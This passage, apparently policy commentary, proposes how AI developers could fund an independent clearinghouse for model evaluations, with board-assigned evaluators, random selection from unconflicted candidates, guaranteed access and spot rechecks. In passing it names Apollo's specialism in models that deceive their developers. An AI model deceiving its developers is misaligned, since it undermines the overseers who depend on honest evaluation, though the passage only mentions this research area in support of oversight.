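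The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body. These developers know more about the technology than anyone else, and a shared standard could stop companies from choosing the easiest test. But if the developers also appointed the body's leaders, they would jointly control the evaluators that each now controls separately.

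A clearinghouse could begin without a new law. Suppose four companies each pay $5 million a year into a pool for three years, with no refund if they dislike a report. A board assigns the evaluators, and the companies don't hold a majority of its seats. Each company can reject one assignment a year if it publishes its reason. The evaluator is guaranteed access for the full three years, so it doesn't have to please the company to be allowed back. The board spends a fifth of the money on second teams that recheck randomly chosen findings, and an outside lawyer rules on disputed redactions.

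Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could do the same job. Few organisations can assess a leading model, and each has its own specialism, such as biological risks for SecureBio and models that deceive their developers for Apollo. The board might have only two or three suitable candidates for an assignment, some of them already working for a competitor. It could still choose at random from those without a conflict, and spend part of the pool on training new evaluators.
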